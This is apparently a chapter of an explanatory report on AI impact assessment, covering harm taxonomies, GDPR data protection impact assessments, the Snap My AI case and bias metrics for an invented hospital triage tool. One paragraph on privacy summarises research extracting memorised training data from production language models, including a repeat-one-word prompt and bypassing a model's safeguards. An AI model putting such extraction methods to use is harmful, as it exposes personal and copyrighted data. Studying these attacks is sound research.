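A harm taxonomy is a list of possible harms arranged by category, and 42005 includes one in an annex. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, sorts its examples into health, consequential services, human rights, democratic structures and performance. SCSP's *Appendix 1 Harm Benefit Category Tables* presents the examples as illustrations, not a complete list.

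Taxonomies and checklists stop a team from forgetting familiar harms, but they are weaker on harms that nobody has listed. They can also make it easy to dismiss an item. Microsoft's bed example marks the prompt about a system working worse for some demographic groups as not applicable, though predictions of length of stay could well be less accurate for some groups. Microsoft refers teams to a separate company standard for privacy, so a triage team relying on the prompts alone would get little help in thinking about the brother in the patient's notes.

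The form also influences what people notice. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Johnson and Heidari in which students played roles in an organisation and used three different templates. The template's design affected how the students perceived the risks and whom they held responsible for potential harm.

Bogucka and colleagues developed a template over five versions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They filled it in for an app that supports meetings and showed the result to 13 people, who found it more complete and broader than a report with the usual structure. This is evidence that readers prefer the new report, but not that a team using the template would discover more harms.

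Scenario writing is better suited to harms that build up over several steps. In one method, the Futures Wheel, a team writes the AI use in the middle of a page, supposes that it has become common, and asks what happens next. The team then asks the same question about each answer, working outwards through three rings. For the triage tool, nurses might rely on the labels, lose practice at sorting by hand, and then sort badly when the server fails. In another method, Empathy Mapping, the team chooses one affected person and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.

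Scenarios are limited by what the participants already know. The Futures Wheel may make this worse, because it usually requires everyone to agree that an effect is plausible before it is recorded, so the group can discard an effect that only one member has seen happen.

Records of past incidents can help a team identify harms it would not have imagined. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases and counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. More than two-thirds came from a monitor that works from news reports, so incidents that never reach the news are likely to be missing. For example, a patient's death after a long wait may not appear in any database, particularly if her family never learns that a tool triaged her.

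Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after each one. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as damage to the news environment or to democratic processes. This is not surprising, because companies write these filings for investors. But a hospital that relied on them to learn about its supplier's tool could mistake a general risk assessment for an account of harm to patients.

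Social media is another source, but it has its own bias. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a harm taxonomy from comments on Reddit, whose users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated. It warns that the taxonomy therefore probably under-represents harms to older adults, women and people who do not speak English. These groups include many of the patients a triage hospital should worry about most.

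Consultation can reach people who are missing from the databases, but those people can describe only what they have noticed. A patient may know that she waited for hours but not why. The hospital would have to show her how the tool works before asking her what could go wrong.

### Language models as brainstorming partners

Several research tools now use language models to list harms. AHA! generates examples of harm for each group of stakeholders, and Farsight retrieves incident reports that resemble the application a developer is building. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents for a new product by comparing technical, operational and user-facing attributes, which should help when two systems have similar descriptions but very different users.

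In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether AI assistance improves a team's work. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with AI assistance and some without, and judged the results on qualities such as plausibility and uniqueness. AI assistance improved the assessments of a chatbot companion but did little to improve those of a system that allocates kidneys for transplant.

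The triage tool resembles the kidney system more than the chatbot, so the hospital should not expect a model to replace its nurses' knowledge. However, the evidence comes from only ten workshops, and newer models may do better on specialised uses. Participants relied on the AI less when coming up with ideas than when grouping them and planning mitigations. Govers and colleagues recommend that the AI offer only hints early on, and step in only when a team is stuck. The hospital could have its staff and patients write their own list first, then ask a model what they have missed.

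### When the impact drifts from the harm

Assessors who find a harm must still record it as an impact. The impact is only a stand-in for the harm, and Watkins and colleagues warn that the two may stop matching. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) traces how this happens in several fields. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate the pollutants in a river, but the harm is the illness of people who drink from it. An organisation that works to improve the measure can do so without reducing the harm.

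Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the company commissioned a human rights assessment from a consulting firm, which reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. One impact it recorded was that accounts spreading hate speech "may not be identified and removed". They say the report did not mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Together with public pressure, however, the report led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the military.

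A system can also be built to predict a stand-in for what it is meant to detect. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool predicts whether somebody will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Those outcomes record what neighbours and officials do, not whether abuse occurred. Eticas found a similar problem in a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the system detected poverty in practice.

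The count of 300 missed patients could drift in the same way. To count them, the hospital must decide which patients were truly urgent, and the easiest test might be whether a ward admitted them within a day. A patient who was sent home and died there would then count as not urgent, and the hospital could improve its figures by admitting fewer people.

Metcalf and colleagues describe a further difficulty, the "assessor's regress". Assessors find harms by doing an assessment, but they need to know which harms exist to judge whether the assessment was adequate. No team can therefore prove that its list of harms is complete, yet the rubric in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives its top grade to a team that has evaluated "all the potential impacts". A reviewer could at least check whether a team has earned the grade below, which requires evaluating the most consequential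 and likely impacts.

Harm is still worth measuring despite these problems. If the hospital records only that waiting is distressing, nobody can show next year that it has become worse, and no regulator can order an improvement. Metcalf and colleagues themselves hold that accountability requires an agreed definition of impact. They propose keeping the measure as close to the harm as possible and letting an outside forum with the power to demand changes decide whether it is close enough. For the hospital, that might mean following up a sample of patients marked "can wait", including those it sent home, and having someone outside the department review the cases.

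### Whether to involve affected people

Much of the case for participation rests on what affected people know. Metcalf and colleagues argue that they are often the foremost experts on the harms they regularly encounter and on how to avoid them. A deaf patient, for example, may know that people who do not hear their names lose their place in the queue, which the tool's developers would be unlikely to guess. Another argument is fairness, since affected people bear the consequences if the assessors choose the wrong measure.

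Consultation takes time, however, and attendees are often not the people most at risk. A patient with a stroke cannot attend a workshop, and a parent with two jobs may not have an evening free. An organisation can also hold a meeting after making its decision and cite the meeting as approval. Metcalf and colleagues concede that community expertise will not repair a bad design, and that no single group, whether a regulator, a company or a community, knows enough to assess a system alone. These problems are stronger reasons to consult early and combine patients' accounts with other evidence than to avoid consulting at all.

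Funding for these assessments is harder to find. techUK, the British technology trade body, acknowledges in *Why consider AI system impact assessments* that organisations struggle to tie them to a commercial need. Metcalf and colleagues want organisations to compensate affected people for their expertise, which would increase the cost. Practical experience is still limited, although a community assessment in San José and pilots in the Netherlands have added to it.

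Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the capacity to scrutinise AI develops where someone will pay for it. They counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in a decade. They propose that development banks and philanthropic funders make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. As auditors they would benefit from this, but the argument is sound where no regulator requires an evaluation and the people affected can't afford one.

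If the hospital pays, it may prefer participants who are unlikely to object. It could reduce this problem by paying patients a fixed fee, letting an independent patients' group choose them, and publishing their objections alongside its replies. That would still leave out the people named in patients' notes, who are the hardest to consult because the hospital would have to search the notes to find them.

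## Assessing privacy

Privacy has the most settled procedure of the four areas, because EU law has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since 2018. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places this duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with such data, from collecting it to deleting it. If the hospital with the hypothetical triage tool is in the EU, it needs a DPIA regardless of when the AI Act's requirements take effect.

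### When Article 35 applies

A controller must carry out a DPIA before it begins any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", particularly if it uses new technology. Three kinds of processing always require one:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of criminal records or of "special categories" of data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin
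- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area

The triage tool clearly falls under the second, since it reads the health records of 60,000 patients a year.

For less obvious cases, controllers can use the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national regulators. The template lists further warning signs, including scoring people, combining datasets and processing data about people who cannot easily object. The EDPB consulted on it until 9 June 2026 and has not yet adopted a final version. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* explains that controllers may use another format if it contains what Article 35(7) requires.

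### From description to decision

Article 35(7) of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment to include a description of the processing, a test of its necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures that address those risks.

The description covers each item of data, its purpose, who receives it and how long they keep it. In the EDPB's template, the controller also traces the data through collection, use, storage, sharing and deletion. For the triage tool, tracing the data would show whether a referral letter stays on the hospital's computers or passes through the supplier's.

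Processing is necessary if it achieves its purpose and no less intrusive method would work equally well. The EDPB expects evidence for this, such as a comparison with the alternatives. Proportionality is a separate question, because even the least intrusive method may do people more harm than good. The hospital would have to weigh faster treatment for some patients against the tool's effects on the privacy and other rights of all patients.

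The template divides the risks into those that arise when the processing works as planned and those that come from malfunctions, accidents and unlawful acts, including data theft. This division is sensible because a team that thinks of privacy only as secrecy would miss the first group. For instance, the tool could use a patient's old psychiatric notes exactly as its designers intended and still intrude on her privacy.

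The controller then lists its controls, marks each as planned, partly in place or in place, and estimates the risk that remains. It records the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people concerned or its reasons for not seeking them.

The template allows four decisions: reject the processing, approve it, approve it on conditions, or consult the regulator. Article 36 requires a controller to consult the regulator before processing starts if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to mitigate it. The EDPB applies this requirement when the risk remains high after mitigation and the controller still wants to proceed, although the literal wording could cover any project whose risk is high before mitigation. The DPIA includes a test of alternatives and an option to reject the processing, both of which are missing from the AI Act's FRIA.

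### The 2026 reform

None of these duties has changed yet, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

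The proposal would keep the DPIA. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not require one, along with a common template and method. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, described the common templates and lists as steps in the right direction (2026). A hospital planning a DPIA now should follow the current text.

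### The triage tool's data

The hospital holds far more information than the tool needs. Connecting the tool to the whole record is usually easier than choosing fields, but the necessity test requires the hospital to choose only the fields the tool needs.

| Information (invented case) | Does the sorting need it? | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, age, pulse and blood pressure | Yes | Give it to the tool |
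| Current medicines | Yes, since a blood thinner makes a head injury more dangerous | Give it to the tool |
| Old psychiatric notes | Unclear | Test the tool with and without them |
| Address, employer, marital status | No, they are merely available | Withhold them |
| A relative's illness, mentioned in a letter | Sometimes, as with early heart disease in the family | Keep the illness and the relationship, remove the name |

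If it is unclear whether the tool needs the psychiatric notes, the hospital could run two versions on the same past cases, one with the notes and one without. If both versions catch 5,700 of the 6,000 urgent patients, and neither misses sicker patients than the other, the notes are not necessary. If the version without the notes does worse, the hospital has evidence for including them, but it must still decide whether the improvement justifies the intrusion on patients' privacy.

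Personal information is harder to limit in free text than in form fields. A referring doctor may write that the patient's brother died of a heart attack at 41, which is relevant to her chest pain, and that her husband drinks, which probably is not. Software can remove most names, but "her brother" still identifies him to anyone who knows the family. The hospital could ask referring doctors to leave out details about relatives that don't affect treatment, which would also give the nurse less to read.

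Different records need different retention periods. The letter is part of the medical record and stays there for as long as the law requires. The tool's working copy is not needed after the nurse has reviewed the result, and the supplier may not need a copy at all. The hospital should keep the result, the version of the tool and the nurse's decision for longer. Deleting them too would protect privacy, but the hospital would then be unable to find out how many of the 300 missed patients the nurse catches.

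### What AI adds

A language model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The model eventually began to produce other text, which they compared with a large collection of web pages. For about $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

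Later models had better defences, but these did not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models from 2025 the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 77% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. They recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

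These figures do not apply directly to a hospital. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in training, and a famous novel appears on the web many times, whereas most referral letters appear once. A patient with a chronic illness is more exposed, because twenty letters may repeat the same facts about her. The supplier can measure the risk by adding letters about fictional patients to the training data and checking whether the finished model will complete them. The triage tool cannot reproduce a letter as long as its only output is "urgent" or "can wait", but it could if the hospital turned it into an agent that writes messages.

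AI can also infer things that nobody disclosed. A model might infer from a list of medicines that a patient is pregnant or has HIV, even if the hospital left the diagnosis out of the data. A DPIA that lists only the data going into a system will miss these inferences, so assessors should list them as data too and check whether the system stores or displays them.

Reuse is a problem because training data was nearly always collected for another purpose. The hospital collected the letters to treat patients, and the GDPR's ban on processing health data has an exception for diagnosis and care. Using the letters to train the supplier's next version is a new purpose, so the hospital has to check that it is compatible with the original one and find a separate legal ground for it.

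The Commission's proposal would make such reuse easier. The GDPR already treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. According to EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), the proposal would exempt research from the general compatibility test and define research to include technological development that also serves a commercial interest. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that ordinary product development could then pass as research. The objection seems fair for a supplier improving a tool it sells, although the proposed definition requires research to add to existing knowledge or apply it in a new way.

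Deletion is the hardest of these problems to solve after a model has been trained. People have a right to erasure of their data in certain circumstances. A hospital can easily delete a letter from its files, but if the letter was used to train a model, it has already affected the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. No single parameter holds the letter. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without it, which can be very expensive. Filtering the output is cheaper but leaves the information in the model.

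Under the Commission's proposal, a developer that found sensitive data in a training set would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. EDRi would allow that only where removal is technically impossible. Under either rule, the hospital has the most control before training starts, when it can still refuse to supply the letters or require the supplier to record which ones went into which version.

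### Snap's five assessments

The best-documented case of a regulator examining a DPIA for a chatbot comes from the United Kingdom, whose version of the GDPR has the same Article 35. The messaging company Snap completed its first DPIA for My AI, which is built on OpenAI's technology, three days before launching the chatbot for paying Snapchat subscribers on 27 February 2023. It opened My AI to all UK users on 19 April.

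The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, asked to see Snap's data protection impact assessment for its chatbot, My AI. Snap at first declined, calling it a "live document", and handed over four versions only after a formal notice. In October 2023 the Commissioner provisionally found that Snap had broken the law. He called this a "worrying failure" to assess the privacy risks to children and other users (ICO, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). He proposed to bar Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment.

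The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes the faults provisionally found in the four versions of Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). They did not give retention periods for the different kinds of data or explain how Snap used conversations for advertising. They rated risks in single words, without reasons. They stated that Snap's policies virtually eliminated one risk but did not describe those policies. Snap had also moved a warning against sharing sensitive information from the notice that new users saw to a support page, without explaining the change in the DPIA.

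The treatment of teenagers was the most serious weakness. In the weeks before the general launch, about 35% of My AI's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. Snap recorded in the DPIAs that the risks would be worse for this group, but the first two listed no extra measures to protect it. In all four, Snap rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". On its face, that should have led Snap to consult the regulator under Article 36.

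Snap replied that the rating was a clerical error. A senior executive testified that the company had settled on "medium" before the launch and that staff copied the mistake from one version to the next without noticing it. The Commissioner accepted this but observed that a process Snap called rigorous had let the error through four times. If the assessors had written even two sentences of reasoning beside the rating, someone would probably have noticed the mismatch.

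Snap submitted a fifth DPIA in November 2023. It traced the data step by step between Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It also set retention periods, such as 180 days for the technical data attached to each query. It described seven general risks, including one to people whom users mention in their chats, and explained which alternative measures Snap had rejected for each risk and why. It listed protections for teenagers, such as age-appropriate answers. Snap later restored the warning and let parents switch the chatbot off.

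In May 2024 the Commissioner decided that the fifth version complied, so he never ordered Snap to stop. The ICO (2024) described the investigation as a "warning shot for industry". The Commissioner judged only that Snap had now considered whether people would be more tentative with a chatbot than with a search engine, and had written down its reasoning. He did not assess whether Snap's conclusions were right, including its belief that they would be.

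Poor risk assessment is a common finding elsewhere too. *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (Dewitte, 2024) reviewed 177 decisions on data protection by design from 24 countries, up to the end of 2023. In the largest group, regulators criticised a missing or inadequate risk assessment. For example, the Polish regulator reprimanded a waste company that had printed the addresses of people in quarantine for COVID-19 without considering human error as a source of risk. Cases that reach a regulator are not a fair sample of all organisations, so the review cannot show how many DPIAs are inadequate.

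### Rights other than data protection

Whether a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) should cover harms that have little to do with privacy, such as a triage tool sending a man with a stroke to the waiting room, is disputed. This is partly because Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA when there is a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", but describes it as an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data".

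In its Snap decision, the ICO takes the broad view, interpreting "rights and freedoms" as people's rights in general, and in UK law specifically those in the European Convention on Human Rights. Snap's fifth DPIA shows that this can work. In it, Snap considered whether My AI would give biased or harmful answers, make teenagers lonelier or keep them from learning to do their own research. On this reading, the hospital's DPIA should cover the stroke patient's right to life, because the tool endangers him by processing his data.

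In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advisory note for researchers seeking EU funds, Mantelero (2026) does not dispute that reading of the law but objects to what happens in practice. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes him as finding that "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". Mantelero adds that assessors who do consider other rights tend to justify their decision in data protection categories, which obscures their reasoning about those rights. For example, a hospital might record the stroke patient's delay as a breach of the "accuracy principle", which would not tell a reader that he could die.

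Organisations seldom publish their DPIAs, so outsiders cannot easily check how common this is. It is plausible, though, because data protection officers usually lead the work and know data protection best. The two views are compatible if the law requires more than most assessors deliver, as Snap's first four attempts suggest.

Even a thorough DPIA can miss some of the people a system harms, because Article 35(7) requires an assessment of the risks to data subjects, the people whose data the controller processes. For example, a daughter who gives up work to care for a patient harmed by a delay may not appear in the hospital's data.

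### A joint template

An organisation that must carry out both a DPIA and a FRIA can combine them. The Catalan data protection authority's combined template, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, opens with questions that serve both assessments. The organisation states whether it uses personal data, whether it will use the data for another purpose, and whether the AI could affect the fundamental rights of the people concerned or of third parties. It also states whether a less intrusive method, such as synthetic data, would give the same results.

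The template has four parts. In the first, the organisation describes the data, the operations, the AI system and everyone involved in the processing. In the second, it works out whether it needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. The third part is the DPIA, which has sections on necessity, on controls for each data protection right and on security. The fourth is the FRIA, which has its own questionnaire and rating tables. Both assessments use the same description, which saves work, but the organisation completes them separately, so it cannot use a good result on data protection in place of a finding about someone's health or liberty.

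The DPIA takes up about 40 of the template's 64 pages and the FRIA about five. Page counts are a crude measure, because the GDPR has more detailed rules to check and a short questionnaire can draw long answers. Still, a data protection officer who has just completed 40 pages on familiar topics may have little energy left for the FRIA. The hospital could give the FRIA to an emergency doctor and a patients' representative, who are more likely to start with the man in the waiting room.

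## Assessing bias

A hospital can protect its patients' data well and still use a triage tool that works worse for some patients than for others. To check for this, assessors compare outcomes across groups of patients, such as how often the tool marks members of each group as urgent, and errors, such as how often it misses an urgent patient. They also compare the quality of the data on each group, because the tool has less information when records are sparse or letters are written in a hurry.

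Outcomes are the easiest to compare because the tool can log every label it gives. To count errors, the hospital must also find out which patients were actually urgent, which means following up those it told to wait.

### Selection rates and miss rates

Assessors use three simple measures for most of this work.

- Selection rate = people in a group whom the system selects ÷ all people in that group
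- Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate
- Miss rate = urgent patients in a group whom the tool marks "can wait" ÷ all urgent patients in that group

"Selection" can mean a job interview, a loan or, in the triage case, an "urgent" label. Statisticians call the miss rate the false negative rate.

Suppose the hospital divides its patients into group A, who speak the country's main language at home, and group B, who do not. The figures, like the rest of the case, are invented.

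| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a year | 45,000 | 15,000 |
| Truly urgent | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Marked urgent | 6,750 (15%) | 2,250 (15%) |
| Urgent patients missed | 180 | 120 |
| Miss rate | 4% | 8% |

The tool selects 15% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0, the most equal result possible. Yet an urgent patient in group B is twice as likely as one in group A to end up in the waiting room. If the tool worked as well for group B as for group A, it would miss 60 urgent group B patients a year instead of 120.

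Both results can be true because a selection rate counts every "urgent" label, right or wrong. Of the 2,250 patients in group B whom the tool marks urgent, 1,380 are urgent and 870 are not. The tool misses a larger share of urgent patients in group B than in group A, but it also wrongly marks a slightly larger share of non-urgent patients as urgent (6.4% against 6.0%), so the two errors cancel out in the selection rate. A patient with sepsis whom the tool misses gains nothing when it wrongly prioritises someone with a sprained ankle.

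### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US federal agencies issued in 1978. It is based on the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a hiring practice that shuts out more members of one group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect.

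The rule has spread beyond hiring law. *Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022) describes it as the dominant model of discrimination in algorithmic fairness research, open-source fairness tools and technology companies, although it lacks a clear empirical basis. They point out that it suits machine learning because developers can use statistical techniques to satisfy it.

Lawyers and researchers object to treating the four-fifths rule as a legal test. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but the ratio alone doesn't establish whether an employer has broken the law. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) uses 0.8 as a benchmark for a Spanish audit but notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a figure, though both prohibit indirect discrimination.

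The rule is even weaker as a general test of fairness. It was made for situations where being selected is the benefit, and it ignores whether the selections were correct. The triage tool passes with the best possible score. It would pass even if the hospital applied the rule only to urgent patients, because the tool catches 96% of them in group A and 92% in group B, a ratio of 0.96. But it misses 4% of urgent patients in group A and 8% in group B, a ratio of 2. An assessor who reports only one of these ratios can make the two groups' results look nearly equal or very unequal.

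The rule's standing in American law is now also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by holding them liable for unequal results regardless of intent. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. But the opinion does not amend Title VII, and people can still bring disparate-impact claims privately or under state law, so American employers still have reason to calculate the ratio (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

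### When base rates differ

In the triage case, the base rate, which is the share of patients who are urgent, is one in ten in each group. When base rates differ between groups, several measures that each seem fair can be impossible to satisfy together.

In a second invented hospital, 10% of younger patients and 20% of older patients are urgent. A perfect tool would mark exactly those patients, and its impact ratio would be 0.5, so it would fail the four-fifths rule badly despite making no mistakes. To raise the ratio to 1.0, the hospital would have to make some urgent older patients wait or mark some non-urgent younger patients as urgent.

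Real tools make errors, which creates another conflict. Suppose this hospital's tool misses 5% of urgent patients in both age groups and wrongly marks 6% of non-urgent patients in both as urgent. Its labels are still more reliable for one age group than the other, even though the error rates are equal.

| Per 1,000 patients (invented) | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 100 | 200 |
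| Urgent patients missed | 5 | 10 |
| Wrongly marked urgent | 54 | 48 |
| Marked urgent in total | 149 | 238 |
| Share of "urgent" labels that are correct | 64% | 80% |
| Share of "can wait" labels that are wrong | 0.6% | 1.3% |

A nurse at this hospital should trust an "urgent" label more, and a "can wait" label less, for an old patient than for a young one. If the hospital required each label to be equally reliable for both groups, it would have to accept different error rates between them.

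The arithmetic is general. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *c* the share of its urgent patients whom the tool catches, and *f* the share of its non-urgent patients whom the tool wrongly marks. The share of "urgent" labels that are correct is then

*cp* ÷ (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

As long as the tool catches some urgent patients and raises some false alarms, this share rises with *p*. If two groups have the same *c* and *f* but different base rates, an "urgent" label is therefore more reliable for the group with the higher base rate. A tool that raises fewer false alarms narrows this gap, but only a tool that raises none would close it.

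Which measure should come first depends on whose losses matter most, so calculation cannot settle the choice. For triage, the miss rate is the strongest candidate, because a missed patient can die, while a false alarm mostly takes up other people's time. An employer might reasonably prefer selection rates if it calculates its misses from old performance reviews that it does not trust.

The assessment should record this choice as a value judgement, along with who made it, why, and the results on the measures that were not chosen. Before it sees any results, the hospital should also decide how large a gap it will tolerate. Otherwise it will be tempted to adopt whichever measure the tool passes, and a supplier could truthfully report an impact ratio of 1.0.

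Closing the gap between groups A and B involves similar choices. The hospital could lower the score at which the tool marks any patient as "urgent". The tool would then miss fewer urgent patients in both groups, but many of the 54,000 non-urgent patients would wait longer behind others wrongly marked urgent. The hospital could lower the threshold for group B only, but it would then treat two patients with the same score differently, which discrimination law may forbid. Getting better information about group B, for instance by having an interpreter confirm the main symptom on arrival, avoids that trade-off but costs money.

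### Missing data, small groups and combined characteristics

The hospital cannot calculate any of this for groups A and B if it does not record which language patients speak. Such gaps are common. In the employment records that Galdón-Clavell audited, 24% of entries lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5% lacked the country of origin. Assessors should not just drop these entries, because people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the field blank. Assessors can instead treat "not recorded" as a separate group and check whether the tool misses more of its members. Collecting more data is better, but some of it, such as ethnic origin, is sensitive personal data that needs its own legal justification.

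Wrong data is harder to notice than missing data. If doctors often overlook a group's illnesses, the records will list some of its urgent patients as people who could wait, and the group will look well served. When the hospital follows up a sample of "can wait" patients, it should therefore include enough patients from every group.

Error rates are harder to interpret in small groups. In a group with 25 urgent patients, missing one gives a miss rate of 4% and missing two gives 8%. These are the same rates as in groups A and B, but here the difference is one person. Groups A and B have 4,500 and 1,500 urgent patients, so a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in a million times if the tool worked equally well for both. Assessors should therefore report the number of people behind each rate and a test of statistical significance.

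An assessment should still report results for small groups, but with caution. The Spanish records contained 285 entries for non-binary candidates, against more than 240,000 each for men and women. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of the non-binary candidates and forwarded none to an employer, while it shortlisted 11.9% of the men. Galdón-Clavell reports this result as indicative, because chance is unlikely to explain it but the size of the disadvantage is uncertain. A hospital with a group that small could pool several years of data or read every missed case individually.

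The tool might work tolerably well for women, for older patients and for group B, but badly for older women in group B. Checking combinations like this makes the groups smaller again. If the hospital divides its patients by sex, two language groups and five age bands, it gets 20 subgroups with an average of 300 urgent patients and 15 misses each. With numbers that small, the hospital could notice a very bad result but not detect a moderately bad one. A sensible approach would be to choose in advance the combinations that nurses and patients have reason to worry about.

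### When the output is text

The triage tool reads free text but outputs one of two labels, so its errors are easy to count. If the hospital instead used a language model to summarise each letter for the nurse, there would be no label to check.

Assessors often test for bias by copying a letter, changing one detail, such as the patient's sex, name or fluency in English, and comparing the model's summaries of the two versions. Because a language model can summarize the same letter differently each time, they run each version repeatedly and check whether the summaries differ more between versions than between runs of the same version.

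Assessors can then judge the summaries by counting the symptoms each one leaves out, or phrases that cast doubt on the patient, such as "claims to be in pain". A more useful test for the hospital would be to have doctors sort patients into "urgent" and "can wait" using the summaries alone, without knowing which version they have. The assessors can then calculate a miss rate. A second language model could grade thousands of summaries cheaply, but it may share the first model's bias, so people should check a sample of its grades.

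Paired tests also have limits. Some differences between the paired outputs are medically correct, because a patient's sex affects the likelihood of certain illnesses. Changing a name can suggest a different age or social class as well as ethnicity. The real letters about group B may also differ from the others in several ways, such as being shorter and vaguer, which a single substitution would not reproduce. General benchmarks for stereotypes are even less relevant to the hospital's problem, because a model could do well on them and still leave out an important symptom.

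### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory bias audits and was the first jurisdiction to require them for commercial hiring tools. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

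The auditor calculates selection rates, or comparable rates for tools that give scores, and the impact ratios between groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The audit does not cover age or disability, and it does not measure errors. If the triage tool sorted job applicants with the same results, its impact ratio would be 1.0, and the audit would not show that it missed twice as many good candidates in group B. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to fix a poor one.

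It also lets employers decide whether it applies to them. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore be covered while another with identical software is not, and an outsider cannot tell whether either is covered.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked for job seekers. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices about their use of a tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

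The other employers did not necessarily break the law, although Galdón-Clavell describes all 391 as covered by it. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers, which is a serious fault in a law that relies on publicity.

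Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may be even-handed, or employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Wright and colleagues cannot prove selective publication, but employers have a motive for it, since a low ratio on a public website could help someone sue them. The audits also omitted a fifth of their impact ratios because the city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

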